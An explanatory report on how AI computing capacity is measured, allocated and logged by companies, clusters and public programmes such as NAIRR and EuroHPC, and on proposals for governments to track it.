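# Tracking how AI computing capacity is allocated and used, and the proposals to report it to governments

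## What does it mean to track compute?

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to build and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. These include graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD sell, and in-house designs such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. Tracking compute means recording who holds these chips, who may use them and for what, and how much of their capacity the work uses. Finance departments, university computing centres, cloud companies and governments all keep such records, mostly for their own reasons, and they often count different things under the same name.

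### Units

An AI model is a large set of numbers, and training or running it consists mostly of multiplying and adding. A single multiplication or addition of decimal numbers is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates trends in AI, writes FLOP for the total number of operations and FLOP/s for the number performed per second.

A chip's speed is hard to interpret without the number format, because chips perform more operations per second on numbers with fewer binary digits. Halving the number of digits usually about doubles the speed. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s (about 2 × 10^15 operations per second) in an 8-bit format, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Its peak in a 16-bit format is roughly half that.

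A GPU-hour is one chip reserved or running for one hour. The unit works for billing, but it is a poor measure of work done. An H100 running at its 8-bit peak for an hour would perform about 7.1 × 10^18 operations and one reserved but left idle would perform none, yet both would count as one GPU-hour. Adding up hours on different chips also makes little sense, because some chips are much faster than others. Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100.

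The H100-equivalent deals with that second problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of the H100, multiplied by the number of chips. A million TPUv7s therefore come to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and one Amazon Trainium2, at 1,299 teraFLOP/s, counts for about two thirds of an H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million. The H100 still serves as the unit, though by the time of that release, in January 2026, it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

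The H100-equivalent is also based on datasheet speeds, which is why Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. A chip generating text is often limited by the speed of its memory, so faster memory can raise its output without changing its rating in H100-equivalents. When Epoch AI built an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, it found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for capacity in 8-bit operations. H100-equivalents are probably less misleading for questions about training, but they still measure the chips' theoretical performance.

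Developers sometimes disclose electrical power instead, in gigawatts. To convert that into a number of chips, an analyst has to guess which chip models draw the power and whether the figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI allows for the whole building drawing 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as the computing equipment.

### Owning, renting, being assigned, using

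The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) points out. They rent most of it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. At the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s, and Anthropic was by most accounts its only or main user. A register of owners, such as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, should list those chips under Amazon, while a register of users should list them under Anthropic. Both entries are correct, but adding them together would count the campus twice.

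Google and Meta each assign their AI labs, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, part of a much larger fleet of chips. The companies use the rest to rank advertisements and run other products, and Google also rents some out, including to Anthropic. Outsiders know much more about the size of each fleet than about how it is divided, so Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

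Even what counts as a developer "using" compute is disputed. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centres. Epoch AI counts that capacity for Anthropic, which pays for the chips and books all the revenue, but not for OpenAI, which before 2026 booked a fifth of the revenue and did not pay for the chips. Including or excluding this capacity can change an estimate by 10 to 25%. The difference matters most when assessing what a developer could do next, because the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. Sales figures also include chips that nobody has switched on yet.

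"Allocation" here means the division of compute among users or purposes, either as planned or as recorded in logs. Suppose a developer sets aside 30% of its chips for experiments in January, but a product launch then takes some of them, and the logs show that experiments have used only 20% by March. Either number could appear in a report as the company's allocation, although the planned 30% is evidence only of what the company intended, not of how it used the chips.

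### What the work is for

Four kinds of work take up most of a developer's compute: training, experiments, external inference, and internal inference. Training produces a model. Experiments are smaller runs that test researchers' ideas, many of which fail. Inference means running an existing model, either for customers (external) or for the developer's own staff and systems (internal). Internal inference includes using a model to write the company's code or generate training data for the next model.

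Research and development (R&D) compute covers training, experiments and the internal inference that supports them. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of its models, so a record of only finished models would omit most of that compute.

Engineers do not necessarily sort their logs this way. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi et al., 2025), a study of the TPUs that run Google's internal workloads, divides jobs into training, real-time serving and bulk inference, which processes large batches with no user waiting for the answer. These categories are useful for tuning machines, but they don't identify a job's purpose. A bulk inference job might process a customer's archive or prepare training data, and telling which requires knowing whose job it was and why they ran it.

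### Utilisation

Utilisation is output divided by capacity. The cloud company Modal (2025) observes that because the units cancel, many different quantities can be called "GPU utilization". These quantities can differ widely. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 identical chips, the operator has assigned 90% of the chips to jobs, 85% of the assigned chips are active at a typical moment, and the active chips reach 40% of their peak speed.

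| Measure | In the example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Chips assigned | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | Has somebody claimed the capacity? |
| Chips active | 765 of the 900 assigned (85%) | Is the claimed capacity running anything? |
| Speed of active chips | 40% of peak | How much arithmetic do the running chips get done? |
| All three multiplied | 30.6% of the fleet's maximum, the equal of 306 chips at full speed | How much work comes out of the whole fleet? |

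A manager deciding whether to buy more chips will look first at the 90%, while an engineer trying to speed up a training run cares about the 40%. Someone estimating how large a model the company could train in three months needs the 31% and how much of the fleet is free for training. People may call any of these figures "utilisation", so a company could truthfully report 90% or 31% for the same week.

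Standard monitoring tools add to the confusion. Nvidia's software defines GPU utilisation as the fraction of time in which at least one program is running on the chip, as CoreWeave's *Measuring MFU and job performance* explains. This figure doesn't measure how much of the chip's capacity is in use. Nvidia's slides on tuning Facebook's AI workloads give an extreme example, in which a single thread that runs without pause registers as 100% utilisation while occupying 0.1% of the chip's resources.

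Engineers mostly measure the speed of active chips by model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which is the number of operations the model strictly needs divided by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. MFU excludes the repeated calculations that some training methods use to save memory. Datasheets often give a second peak figure "with sparsity", for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. This figure is double the ordinary one, so dividing by it halves the MFU. In the published reports that CoreWeave cites, well-tuned training runs of large dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, reach an MFU of about 40%.

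A low MFU does not always indicate waste. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* explains that MFU is naturally low when a model generates text, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If a developer moved half its chips from training models to serving customers, its average MFU would probably fall even if every team did its job well.

Google has a working version of the multiplication in the table. Wongpanich and colleagues multiply three ratios to get what they call ML Productivity Goodput:

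- Scheduling goodput is the chip-time in which a job has all the chips it needs at once, divided by the chip-time of the whole fleet. A large training job cannot start with 95% of its chips, so chips that wait for the remainder do not count.
- Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which the job makes progress that it then saves. If a job crashes, the work since the last saved copy drops out.
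- Program goodput compares the time the calculation would take at the chip's theoretical peak with the time it took.

This is stricter than the invented example, where a chip repeating an hour of lost work would count as active. The paper reports scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of every size. That is close to perfect for the scheduler, but it doesn't measure how much the jobs achieved once they had their chips.

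A leaked figure from xAI (now SpaceXAI) shows how these meanings can be confused. The company had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and an MFU of about 11%, according to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, which relied on a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival firm called that appallingly low, but conceded that most competitors found 40% hard to beat. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, on the technology site Wccftech, presented the figure as the share of chips in use, which MFU does not measure. The Information's account is also unclear, because it attributes low utilisation partly to pauses between runs while researchers study their results. Pauses reduce the number of active chips, not the speed of a running job. If the memo averaged over the whole fleet, including idle time, 11% could mean that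 every chip ran at 11% of peak, which would call for better software. It could also mean that 27.5% of the chips ran at 40% while the rest sat idle, which would call for better planning.

### Why governance researchers turned to compute

Engineers and accountants made these measures for their own purposes. Researchers in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that should steer AI, became interested because they wanted something about AI development that a government could observe and act on. Tim Hwang was among the first to point to computing power, in 2018. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement of the idea. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and not all of them agreed with every claim in it.

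Sastry and colleagues observe that AI systems become more capable as developers train them with more compute. Most product regulation deals with sale and use, but they argue that the use of AI is too hard to police on its own. A finished model needs little hardware to run, it can be stolen, and some harms, such as a design for a pathogen, spread well beyond the computer that produced them. Regulators therefore also need to monitor development, which requires an input they can track. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. Talent is hard to measure, and governments that try to control it risk infringing civil liberties. That leaves the chips, which they say have four helpful properties.

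*Detectability.* Large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power. The paper acknowledges that these signs reveal the building but not the work inside, which the operator would have to report.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by disconnecting it if necessary. Two users also cannot use the same computing power at the same time.

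Compute is quantifiable because one can count chips and look up their speeds. The paper's summary goes further, calling computing power easy to measure, report and verify. That is true of hardware but much less true of its use, because "utilisation" has several meanings. A footnote distinguishes measuring hardware capacity from measuring the compute that went into a particular model, and says methods for the latter are not fully standardised.

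*The supply chain is concentrated.* At the time of writing, one Dutch company, ASML, made all the machines for the most advanced kind of chip lithography, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the leading chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. Nvidia's share is now a weaker guide to AI chips in general because chips designed by Google and Amazon provide so much of the computing capacity, but there are still few designers.

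The paper identifies three uses of compute in governance, based on these four properties. *Visibility* means that policymakers can find out who is developing and deploying advanced AI. *Enforcement* means that they can respond when somebody breaks a rule, for example with technical limits on how many chips can work together. *Allocation* means that governments steer compute towards some actors and projects and away from others, through subsidies, public supercomputers or measures that change the overall pace of AI progress. This differs from how a company divides its own chips among its activities, though a government would need to know that division before trying to influence it.

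Tracking belongs under visibility. Sastry and colleagues list four ways to obtain it: estimates from public information, required reports from developers and cloud providers on large training runs, an international register of chips, and privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads. The other two uses depend on visibility, since a regulator who cannot see where compute goes can hardly tell whether a subsidy has reached its target or whether anyone has broken a limit. Sastry and colleagues also see visibility as useful between states, because secrecy about large investments in compute may lead rivals to assume the worst and build more themselves, although they acknowledge that openness could intensify a race in some cases.

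They acknowledge that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, that better algorithms change what a given amount of compute can achieve, and that some narrow models could be dangerous with very little. They advise leaving small-scale computing alone. They also warn that a regulator's collection of compute reports would attract commercial and foreign spies, so a scheme meant to reduce risk might spread the knowledge it was meant to monitor. These objections affect how much information to collect and who should hold it. Some of the raw data exists whatever governments decide, because cloud providers often bill by the chip-hour and have to know how many each customer has used.

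## How do organisations record their own compute use, and why?

Organisations with many chips rarely have enough for everyone who wants them, so they run a scheduler, a program that decides whose work runs next and on which chips. Most records of compute use originate in the scheduler. Monitoring software adds readings from the chips, and organisations that rent chips also have bills. These systems were set up to share chips, control spending or find faults, so the records cover some matters in detail and omit others.

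### One job, from request to record

Many research clusters schedule jobs with Slurm, a free program. Slurm's *Accounting and Resource Limits* explains that administrators can set it to refuse any job whose user has no entry in its database. An entry combines the cluster, an account, a user name and sometimes a particular group of machines. Accounts can be nested, for example chemistry and physics within science, and each can have a limit. With one optional setting, Slurm starts a job only if the account has enough allowance left for the job to finish. If a researcher asks for 64 chips for up to 24 hours to test a new training method, the allowance must cover all 64 chips for the full 24 hours.

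The researcher's job then waits until enough chips are free at the same time, and larger requests usually wait longer. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in an Alibaba cluster of 10,365 GPUs, jobs that needed eight chips waited a median of 4.8 hours in October 2024, 2.7 times as long as jobs that needed one. Alibaba's scheduler never interrupts high-priority jobs, but it can evict cheaper "spot" jobs to make room for them. Between 10 a.m. and noon, the worst time of day, up to 93.5% of spot runs were evicted, compared with 2.3% at quiet times. Google's scheduler tends to evict medium-sized jobs. Wongpanich and colleagues think this is because restarting the largest jobs takes so many resources.

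The researcher waits five hours for eight machines with eight chips each. The job loads data for an hour and trains for nine hours before a chip fails. The last saved copy of the model, or checkpoint, is an hour old. She resubmits the job, which loads for another hour and trains for seven. The result is then clear, so she saves it and cancels the rest of the run.

The job scheduler Slurm can record a job's name, its user, the machines it ran on, its start and end times, and how it ended. A researcher's experiment might leave two entries, one of 640 GPU-hours marked as failed and one of 512 marked as cancelled. Of these 1,152 GPU-hours, 960 went into training that she kept. An analyst who counted only completed jobs would put her use at zero, even though the experiment answered her question.

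The entries also don't show that the chips did almost nothing while the data loaded. Detecting that requires telemetry, which is regular readings from sensors and counters in the hardware. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) collected readings every second from the 756 GPUs of an academic cluster, covering power, processor and memory activity, clock speed, and traffic between chips and over the network. They matched each reading to a Slurm job by time and chip number, and discarded readings they couldn't match reliably. Even telemetry would not show that the hour before the crash was lost, because the chips were working normally. Finding that lost hour requires comparing the time of the crash with the training program's list of checkpoints.

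An organisation that rents its chips also gets a bill, which normally charges as much for an hour of loading as for an hour of training. The bill can also omit work that the chips did. Duan and colleagues explain that Alibaba cannot charge for a spot job if it evicts the job before the end of its guaranteed time. Alibaba's revenue records would then include fewer chip-hours than its scheduler's log.

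The last step is to link the job to a project. The account usually identifies a team, but a team may do several kinds of work. Slurm therefore lets users attach an optional label to a job, called a workload characterization key, which organisations can use to total compute use across unrelated accounts. To find out how much compute it used for safety testing, for example, a company would need a label of this kind and staff who filled it in correctly.

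### Why they keep the records, and which ones

A finance department needs to know chip-hours, accounts and prices, but it doesn't need to know how hard the chips worked. Sharing a cluster fairly between teams requires less data, because the scheduler only has to compare each account's total use with its limit. The Slurm scheduler has a setting that stores no job records, which its documentation suggests for sites that want limits "but don't really care about utilization".

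Planners need longer records of past use to forecast demand. Duan and colleagues forecast how many chips each organisation on Alibaba's cluster would want from its past demand and a description of its business. One organisation's demand fell by 35.7% at weekends while another's showed no such drop, a difference that a single total for the cluster would have hidden. Old records take up space, so Slurm lets administrators delete job entries after a chosen period, such as twelve months, and choose whether to archive them. The entries for a training run may therefore no longer exist two years later.

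Finding idle chips takes far more data. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, took readings ten times a second on a university cluster. This produced 1.5 gigabytes per machine per day, or roughly 130 gigabytes a day for the whole cluster. They measured how many of each A100 chip's 108 groups of processors were active, instead of using Nvidia's standard utilisation reading, which can show 100% for a nearly idle chip.

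To account for energy use, an operator has to know how much power each job draws. Slurm calculates energy for a whole machine, so if two jobs share a machine, each job's figure includes the other's consumption. Lei and colleagues instead read the power of each chip. Over 31 days, the GPUs in their academic cluster used 74,491 kilowatt-hours, 41.6% of what they would have used at their rated power. Multiplying the number of chips by their rated power would have overstated this cluster's energy use by a factor of 2.4.

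### Long queues and idle chips

Researchers have known for years that a cluster can be crowded and underused at the same time. The usual example is Philly, a Microsoft cluster whose job records became public in 2019. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the cluster software company Lablup, cites a GPU utilisation of about 52% for Microsoft's clusters.

Sheinberg and colleagues found lower chip use on a more crowded machine. They tracked 7,399 jobs from 150 users on 319 A100s for ten days in autumn 2024. The median wait was almost two hours for jobs that requested one chip and two days for jobs that requested several. On average, only 29% of the chips' processor groups were active, and half the jobs averaged less than 5%.

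One cause is that the scheduler assigns whole chips, so a job that needs a twentieth of a chip keeps other jobs from using the rest. The scheduler also relies on users' estimates of running time, and only about a fifth of these were within a factor of two of the actual time. About a third of the jobs ran until they hit their time limit, although some users intended this. Jobs that never used their chips held 2.8% of the reserved time, which suggests that forgotten jobs were a small part of the problem. These results may not apply to AI companies, because chemistry accounted for 38% of the reserved time on this cluster and computer science for only 5%.

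A Japanese cluster described in *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) is closer to what an AI developer runs. A single project used its 800 H100s to adapt large language models to medicine between December 2024 and March 2025. Jobs on 17 or more machines were 3.3% of the total but used 73.3% of the chip-time. Median utilisation was 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 machines and 23.4% for jobs on one machine, which included data preparation and testing. The cluster would therefore look badly run if utilisation were averaged over jobs, but nearly full if it were averaged over chip-time.

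The 98.4% is probably a measure of time, not speed. In benchmark training runs on the same cluster, MFU was only 36 to 41%.

Records of how jobs ended are just as easy to misread. On the Japanese cluster, cancelled jobs took 73.5% of the chip-time and failed jobs 0.3%. The cancelled runs included much of the project's useful work because, as Konishi and colleagues explain, researchers set a generous maximum length for a run and stop it once the model has stopped improving. The 0.3% includes software errors and leaves out some faults that made users cancel their jobs by hand, so it does not measure hardware faults.

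Lei and colleagues show how much depends on the denominator. They looked at jobs of at least two hours and sorted each second of assigned chip-time into one of three states:

| State of the assigned chip | Share of time | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 61% | 83% |
| Program loaded, almost no activity | 15% | 10% |
| No program loaded | 24% | 7% |

The paper's main result is that chips were idle for 19.7% of the time in which a program was loaded. This is the table's 15% divided by the 76% of assigned time in which a program was loaded. The last two rows add up to 39%, which is the share of assigned time that went unused. Many of the pauses came just after the chip had exchanged data with the rest of its machine (48%) or with the network (17%), so slow data movement is a likely cause. The energy column matters because an idle chip draws more power while a program is loaded. One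 chip drew about 110 watts during such pauses and 35 watts after the program had ended.

All of these figures concern chips that a job already holds. Duan and colleagues measured the share of chips assigned to any job, which ranged from 63% for Nvidia's A800 to 85% for the less powerful A10. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) summarises another study of Alibaba's records, which found that the company had plenty of idle chips, but large jobs could not use many of them because they were scattered across machines, lacked enough ordinary processors to go with them, or were held by user reservations. Duan and colleagues' figures need some caution, because they give 85% for the A10 in October 2024 when they describe the cluster, but 98.7% for the same month when they report the success of their new scheduler.

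### Lost time in large training runs

A large training run keeps its chips assigned for weeks, so breakdowns matter more than queues. The chips work in step, so one failure can stop them all. The best-known example is the language model Llama 3, which Meta trained on up to 16,384 H100 chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed 78% of them to hardware. Because Meta automated recovery, the run still made progress more than 90% of the time.

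Later runs seem to have done better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs with 95 to 97% effective training time and 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Llama 3's rate was about 3.8 if its servers held eight chips each, as is usual for H100s. The rate per server would then have fallen by around 40%, although the two accounts may not count interruptions the same way. Unlike MFU, effective training time doesn't measure speed.

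Lablup studied a smaller run in more detail. From August to December 2025, a group of companies used 504 Nvidia B200 chips to train Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. The operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days, using their own notes and error codes from the chips' driver.

Some problems left no error code because a machine had slowed down without failing. One slow machine holds up all the others at every training step. Operators respond by excluding it from later runs, and three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions. But nobody was measuring the speed of each step, so the operators noticed slow machines only when they compared whole sessions. In another episode, training took more than eight hours to start because of a bottleneck in reading the data, and a scheduler would count those hours as fully assigned.

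Restarts also make it harder to count runs. Lablup's software could automatically retry a failed session about every eleven minutes. It made 73 attempts across 12 chains of retries, and 4 of the chains succeeded. A log with one entry per attempt would contain 73 entries for 12 pieces of work. Anyone calculating one model's total compute would have to combine the entries for that model.

### What the records leave out

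The largest gap in these records is what each job was for. For *OmniPilot* (2026), researchers wanted to learn from 500,000 jobs in a Slurm database so that they could advise users on running language models. The database recorded each job's utilisation and how it ended, but not which model it ran. The researchers could identify only 903 jobs as using vLLM (a popular program for running language models) or something like it, though other jobs may also have done inference. They could have learnt more by reading users' job scripts, but decided against it for privacy reasons.

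Others have guessed the purpose of jobs from indirect evidence. Lei and colleagues sorted jobs into training, serving and bulk inference by keywords in the job's metadata, and warn that the labels are coarse. Konishi and colleagues saw that medium-sized jobs became more common from mid-February, and inferred a move from further training on large datasets to fine-tuning, which adapts a model to particular tasks. This is plausible because they knew what the project was for, but at a company with dozens of projects, the same rise could have many explanations.

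A job's purpose can also change while it is running or when it restarts. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 9,582 manual interruptions of training in three months, mostly to improve the code or try new settings. The work after a restart may therefore differ from the work before it, even if the job's name and label stay the same. A run may also begin as an experiment and go so well that the company turns it into a product. An accounting rule would have to specify whether to count that run's compute as experimentation, based on its original label, or as training, based on its outcome.

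Use of inference servers is even harder to account for, because the same chips may serve both customers and staff. The scheduler may record such a server as a single job that runs for months. To divide that job between the two groups, the company needs a separate log of who sent each request and a rule for converting requests into chip-time. For example, employees might send 10% of the requests but receive 40% of the text because they ask for long pieces of code. The company could then honestly report internal inference as 10% of the server's use if it counts requests, or 40% if it counts text.

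Neither rule settles how to record the time when a service has no requests. *ModelLess* (2026) estimated this idle time by replaying a week of requests to a set of model services, many of them rarely used. If each service had given up its chips after a minute without requests, 47.8% of the week's chip-time would have become free, mostly in stretches of more than an hour. Busier services would presumably have less idle time. Still, a company could substantially increase its recorded "external inference" by counting idle time as customer use.

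Some idle capacity is deliberate. Wongpanich and colleagues mention that Google may leave machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly, and the Solar Open cluster kept three of its 63 machines as spares. Telemetry alone cannot show whether an idle machine is being held in reserve or is not needed. The difference matters when estimating how much compute a developer could move to research at short notice.

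Finally, the logs can have gaps that are hard to see. According to Debian's manual page for sacct, the command that retrieves Slurm's job records, missing measurements are reported as zero, so a zero can mean either that a job used nothing or that nobody measured it. Slurm also starts dropping records if its database is unreachable for too long, and it can lose track of past usage when an administrator removes an account. These problems are probably minor on a well-run cluster, but a total from the log is more reliable if somebody has compared it with the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period.

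### The case for a common standard

Companies have mostly decided for themselves how to record their compute use. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that they should have shared accounting standards for compute, as they do for money. A firm can use several banks and still combine everything into one set of accounts, because the banks and the firm follow the same principles. CSET points out that even two divisions of a large company may keep compute records that can't be compared. This makes it hard for managers to check how their divisions use compute, for auditors to verify it, and for researchers to study how compute affects AI progress or the environment.

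Large companies can afford to build their own tracking systems. CSET thinks small ones would gain more from a standard, because they could adopt ready-made practices and tools. They would also benefit if all cloud providers reported usage in the same format. For example, a start-up might rent from two clouds, one of which reports 100 machine-hours and the other 800 chip-hours. If each machine has eight chips, the start-up has used the same amount of both, but somebody has to know that and convert the figures every month. Existing software only partly solves the problem, since many tools estimate compute instead of measuring it and others work with only one vendor's products. CSET does not quantify the savings. It wants standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to start from what large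 companies already do.

Chip-hours can be accounted for much like money. A standard could specify whether idle time counts, how to treat restarts, and which measure of utilisation to report. It would help less with recording what the compute was used for, because someone who knows has to record whether a run was an experiment or the start of a product. A standard could require a label and define the categories, but the figures would still depend on the people who apply the labels.

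Guidelines for compute accounting have been slow to develop. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) knew of only two openly available sets. One is an *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which recommends how to measure the compute used to train a model. A firm would need further rules to account for all the other uses of its chips.

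## How do governments track the compute they fund or host?

Researchers who want free computing time on a government-funded supercomputer have to explain in advance what they will use it for. The body that awards the time knows the purpose of the work, which company logs often omit, and it can demand a report afterwards. Governments also try to count all the AI compute in their countries, but they have much less information about machines they neither own nor pay for.

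### Applying for time

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) matches researchers and teachers with machines at publicly funded computing centres and with services that companies contribute. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists 13 partner agencies and 28 private contributors.

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) describes how to apply for computing resources. An applicant writes a proposal of up to three pages, about one of which estimates the compute needed. At least two reviewers read it. A committee with a member from every provider then matches approved projects to machines, and may change the amount or the machine. Applicants hear within three months, and getting access takes another one to three weeks. Projects normally have to finish within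 a year, and recipients must file progress reports and a final report. NAIRR publishes each project leader's name, an abstract and the resources awarded. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) describes the same steps.

Reviewers check the estimate much as they would a maths problem. Michael and Middelkoop criticise an example in which the applicant requests 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four A100 chips per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicant mentions experiments of about 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours but doesn't say how many there will be.

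Even a sample request described as excellent doesn't specify which GPU it is for. It lists 200 training runs and requests 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on another type of chip. A run takes about 500 hours on an A100 and half that on an H100, so 50,000 GPU-hours would cover about 100 runs on A100s or 200 on H100s.

Some applicants don't ask for chip time. One sample request is for $16,000 worth of text processing by OpenAI's GPT-4o over twelve months. OpenAI's chips would do that work, but the award records only tokens (the pieces of text a model reads or writes) and dollars.

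The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. EuroHPC gives successful applicants free computing time, and users of its AI services must submit a report when they finish. The Finnish supercomputer centre LUMI describes three access routes for companies. "Playground" provides a small amount of compute within two working days. "Fast Lane" offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with approval within four working days. Larger requests go through a slower competition with fixed deadlines.

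The UK's AI Research Resource also awards time through calls for applications. Its two original machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the resource's capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. Meeting that target would not show how much of the capacity researchers use.

### Metering time and taking it back

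Once a project starts, the scheduler counts the computing hours it uses. NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells applicants who need four chips for 24 hours to request 96 GPU-hours, not 24, which suggests that some applicants get this wrong.

Many projects start late, and their unused time would be wasted if nobody reassigned it. NERSC, a computing centre of the US Department of Energy, takes some of it back during the year. According to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, the time returns to a reserve for other projects, partly because a rush of late starters would lengthen the queues at the end of the year. One version of the rule removes half the difference between planned and actual use. In NERSC's example, a project with 1,000 node-hours for the year planned to use 250 in the first quarter but used 50, so it loses 100. A project that had used nothing would lose 125. Project leaders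 can ask for an exemption, but only in the first quarter.

Because the rule depends on hours charged, a team that fell behind could protect its award by running jobs of little value. NERSC could detect some of these jobs from low chip activity, but not the ones that kept the chips busy.

End-of-project reports add information about results to the operator's record of hours used. A EuroHPC JU call document (2024), for example, gives the project leader three months to describe the results and comment on the use of the machine. Because the report and the operator's record come from different people, they can also be compared.

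Public funding also affects who may see the records. ACCESS, the NSF programme that allocates time on general research supercomputers, treats usage data as public and sharable by default, with some exceptions and safeguards for users. A private cloud provider would normally keep its customers' usage confidential.

### What the published totals measure

Public programmes publish many figures, but most count requests or awards. For example, OpenMined, a non-profit that contributes privacy software to the NAIRR pilot, reports in *One Year In* that researchers requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours in about the first year. The main federally supported machines in Michael and Middelkoop's list held roughly 3,500 GPUs in September 2025, which could supply about 30 million GPU-hours a year if they ran constantly and served only the pilot. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the Department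 of Energy's machines and everything companies contribute.

OpenMined first takes the 100 million hours as a sign of "massive unmet need" for compute, but later in the same article as a sign that "the compute is available" and that data are the real obstacle. The figure isn't enough to tell which is right, since it doesn't show how much time NAIRR awarded or how much the projects used. Applicants who expect a cut may also ask for more than they need. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) awarded 31% of the GPU capacity that researchers requested. French researchers requested 171 million GPU-hours in 2025, according to GENCI, the national supercomputing agency.

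NAIRR's capacity is also easy to overstate, because the participating machines serve other programmes too. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated early on that these machines could together perform 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, about as many as 5,000 H100s. It put the compute allocated to NAIRR projects at 3.2 × 10^24 operations, which the machines could perform in just under ten days at full speed. Even their full capacity was small by industry standards. CSET compared it with Meta's stated plan to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024.

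*Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reported in April 2025 that 80% of partner resources were "engaged and being utilized". This seems to be the share of contributions that somebody was using, not the share of chip time. If a company offered 1,000 chips and one project used ten of them, the contribution could still count as engaged. The overview also reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. By September 2026, NSF counted over 800 research projects. It is now replacing the pilot with a permanent operations centre, and *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award for the centre at $35 million over five years. The duties it lists include a single national portal and user support, but not publishing utilisation figures.

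EuroHPC's total for awarded computing time is in node-hours, where a node is one machine, and it can't be converted into AI compute without knowing how many of those hours were on nodes with GPUs. Wood (2025) reports 30,324 GPUs in operation, another 27,104 on the way, and 145,161,896 node-hours awarded to 2,334 projects. Axner (2026) gave the same number of node-hours in January 2026, so the total was probably a few months old by then. EuroHPC has 7,869 nodes with about four GPUs each and 15,597 with none, so a node-hour could mean about four GPU-hours or zero.

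An earlier breakdown by EuroHPC JU is more informative. Of 90 million node-hours awarded, 1 million went to the call for AI and data-intensive applications. The breakdown groups awards by call, and AI projects could also apply through the larger general calls, so AI's total share may have been more than about 1%.

Some figures cover actual use. Destination Earth, an EU project that simulates the planet's climate and weather, used 4.2 million GPU node-hours and 6.5 million CPU node-hours on EuroHPC machines between 2023 and 2025, according to Wood. *Hardware Utilization*, from CINECA, the Italian centre that runs EuroHPC's Leonardo, treats availability, allocation and utilisation as three separate statistics. The University of Chicago labels the figures for one of its clusters "Allocated, not measured" because they come from the scheduler alone. A government could ask for such a label in any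 compute report, and adding it would take almost no work.

### More review for larger awards

Large requests for computing time already get more scrutiny than small ones. A NAIRR start-up request needs only an online form and an optional page, and gets an answer within two weeks. *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* (Deems, 2026) describes a ten-page proposal and a review panel for the largest requests to ACCESS. These checks protect a scarce resource, so reviewers assess whether the science is good and the team can use the machine well.

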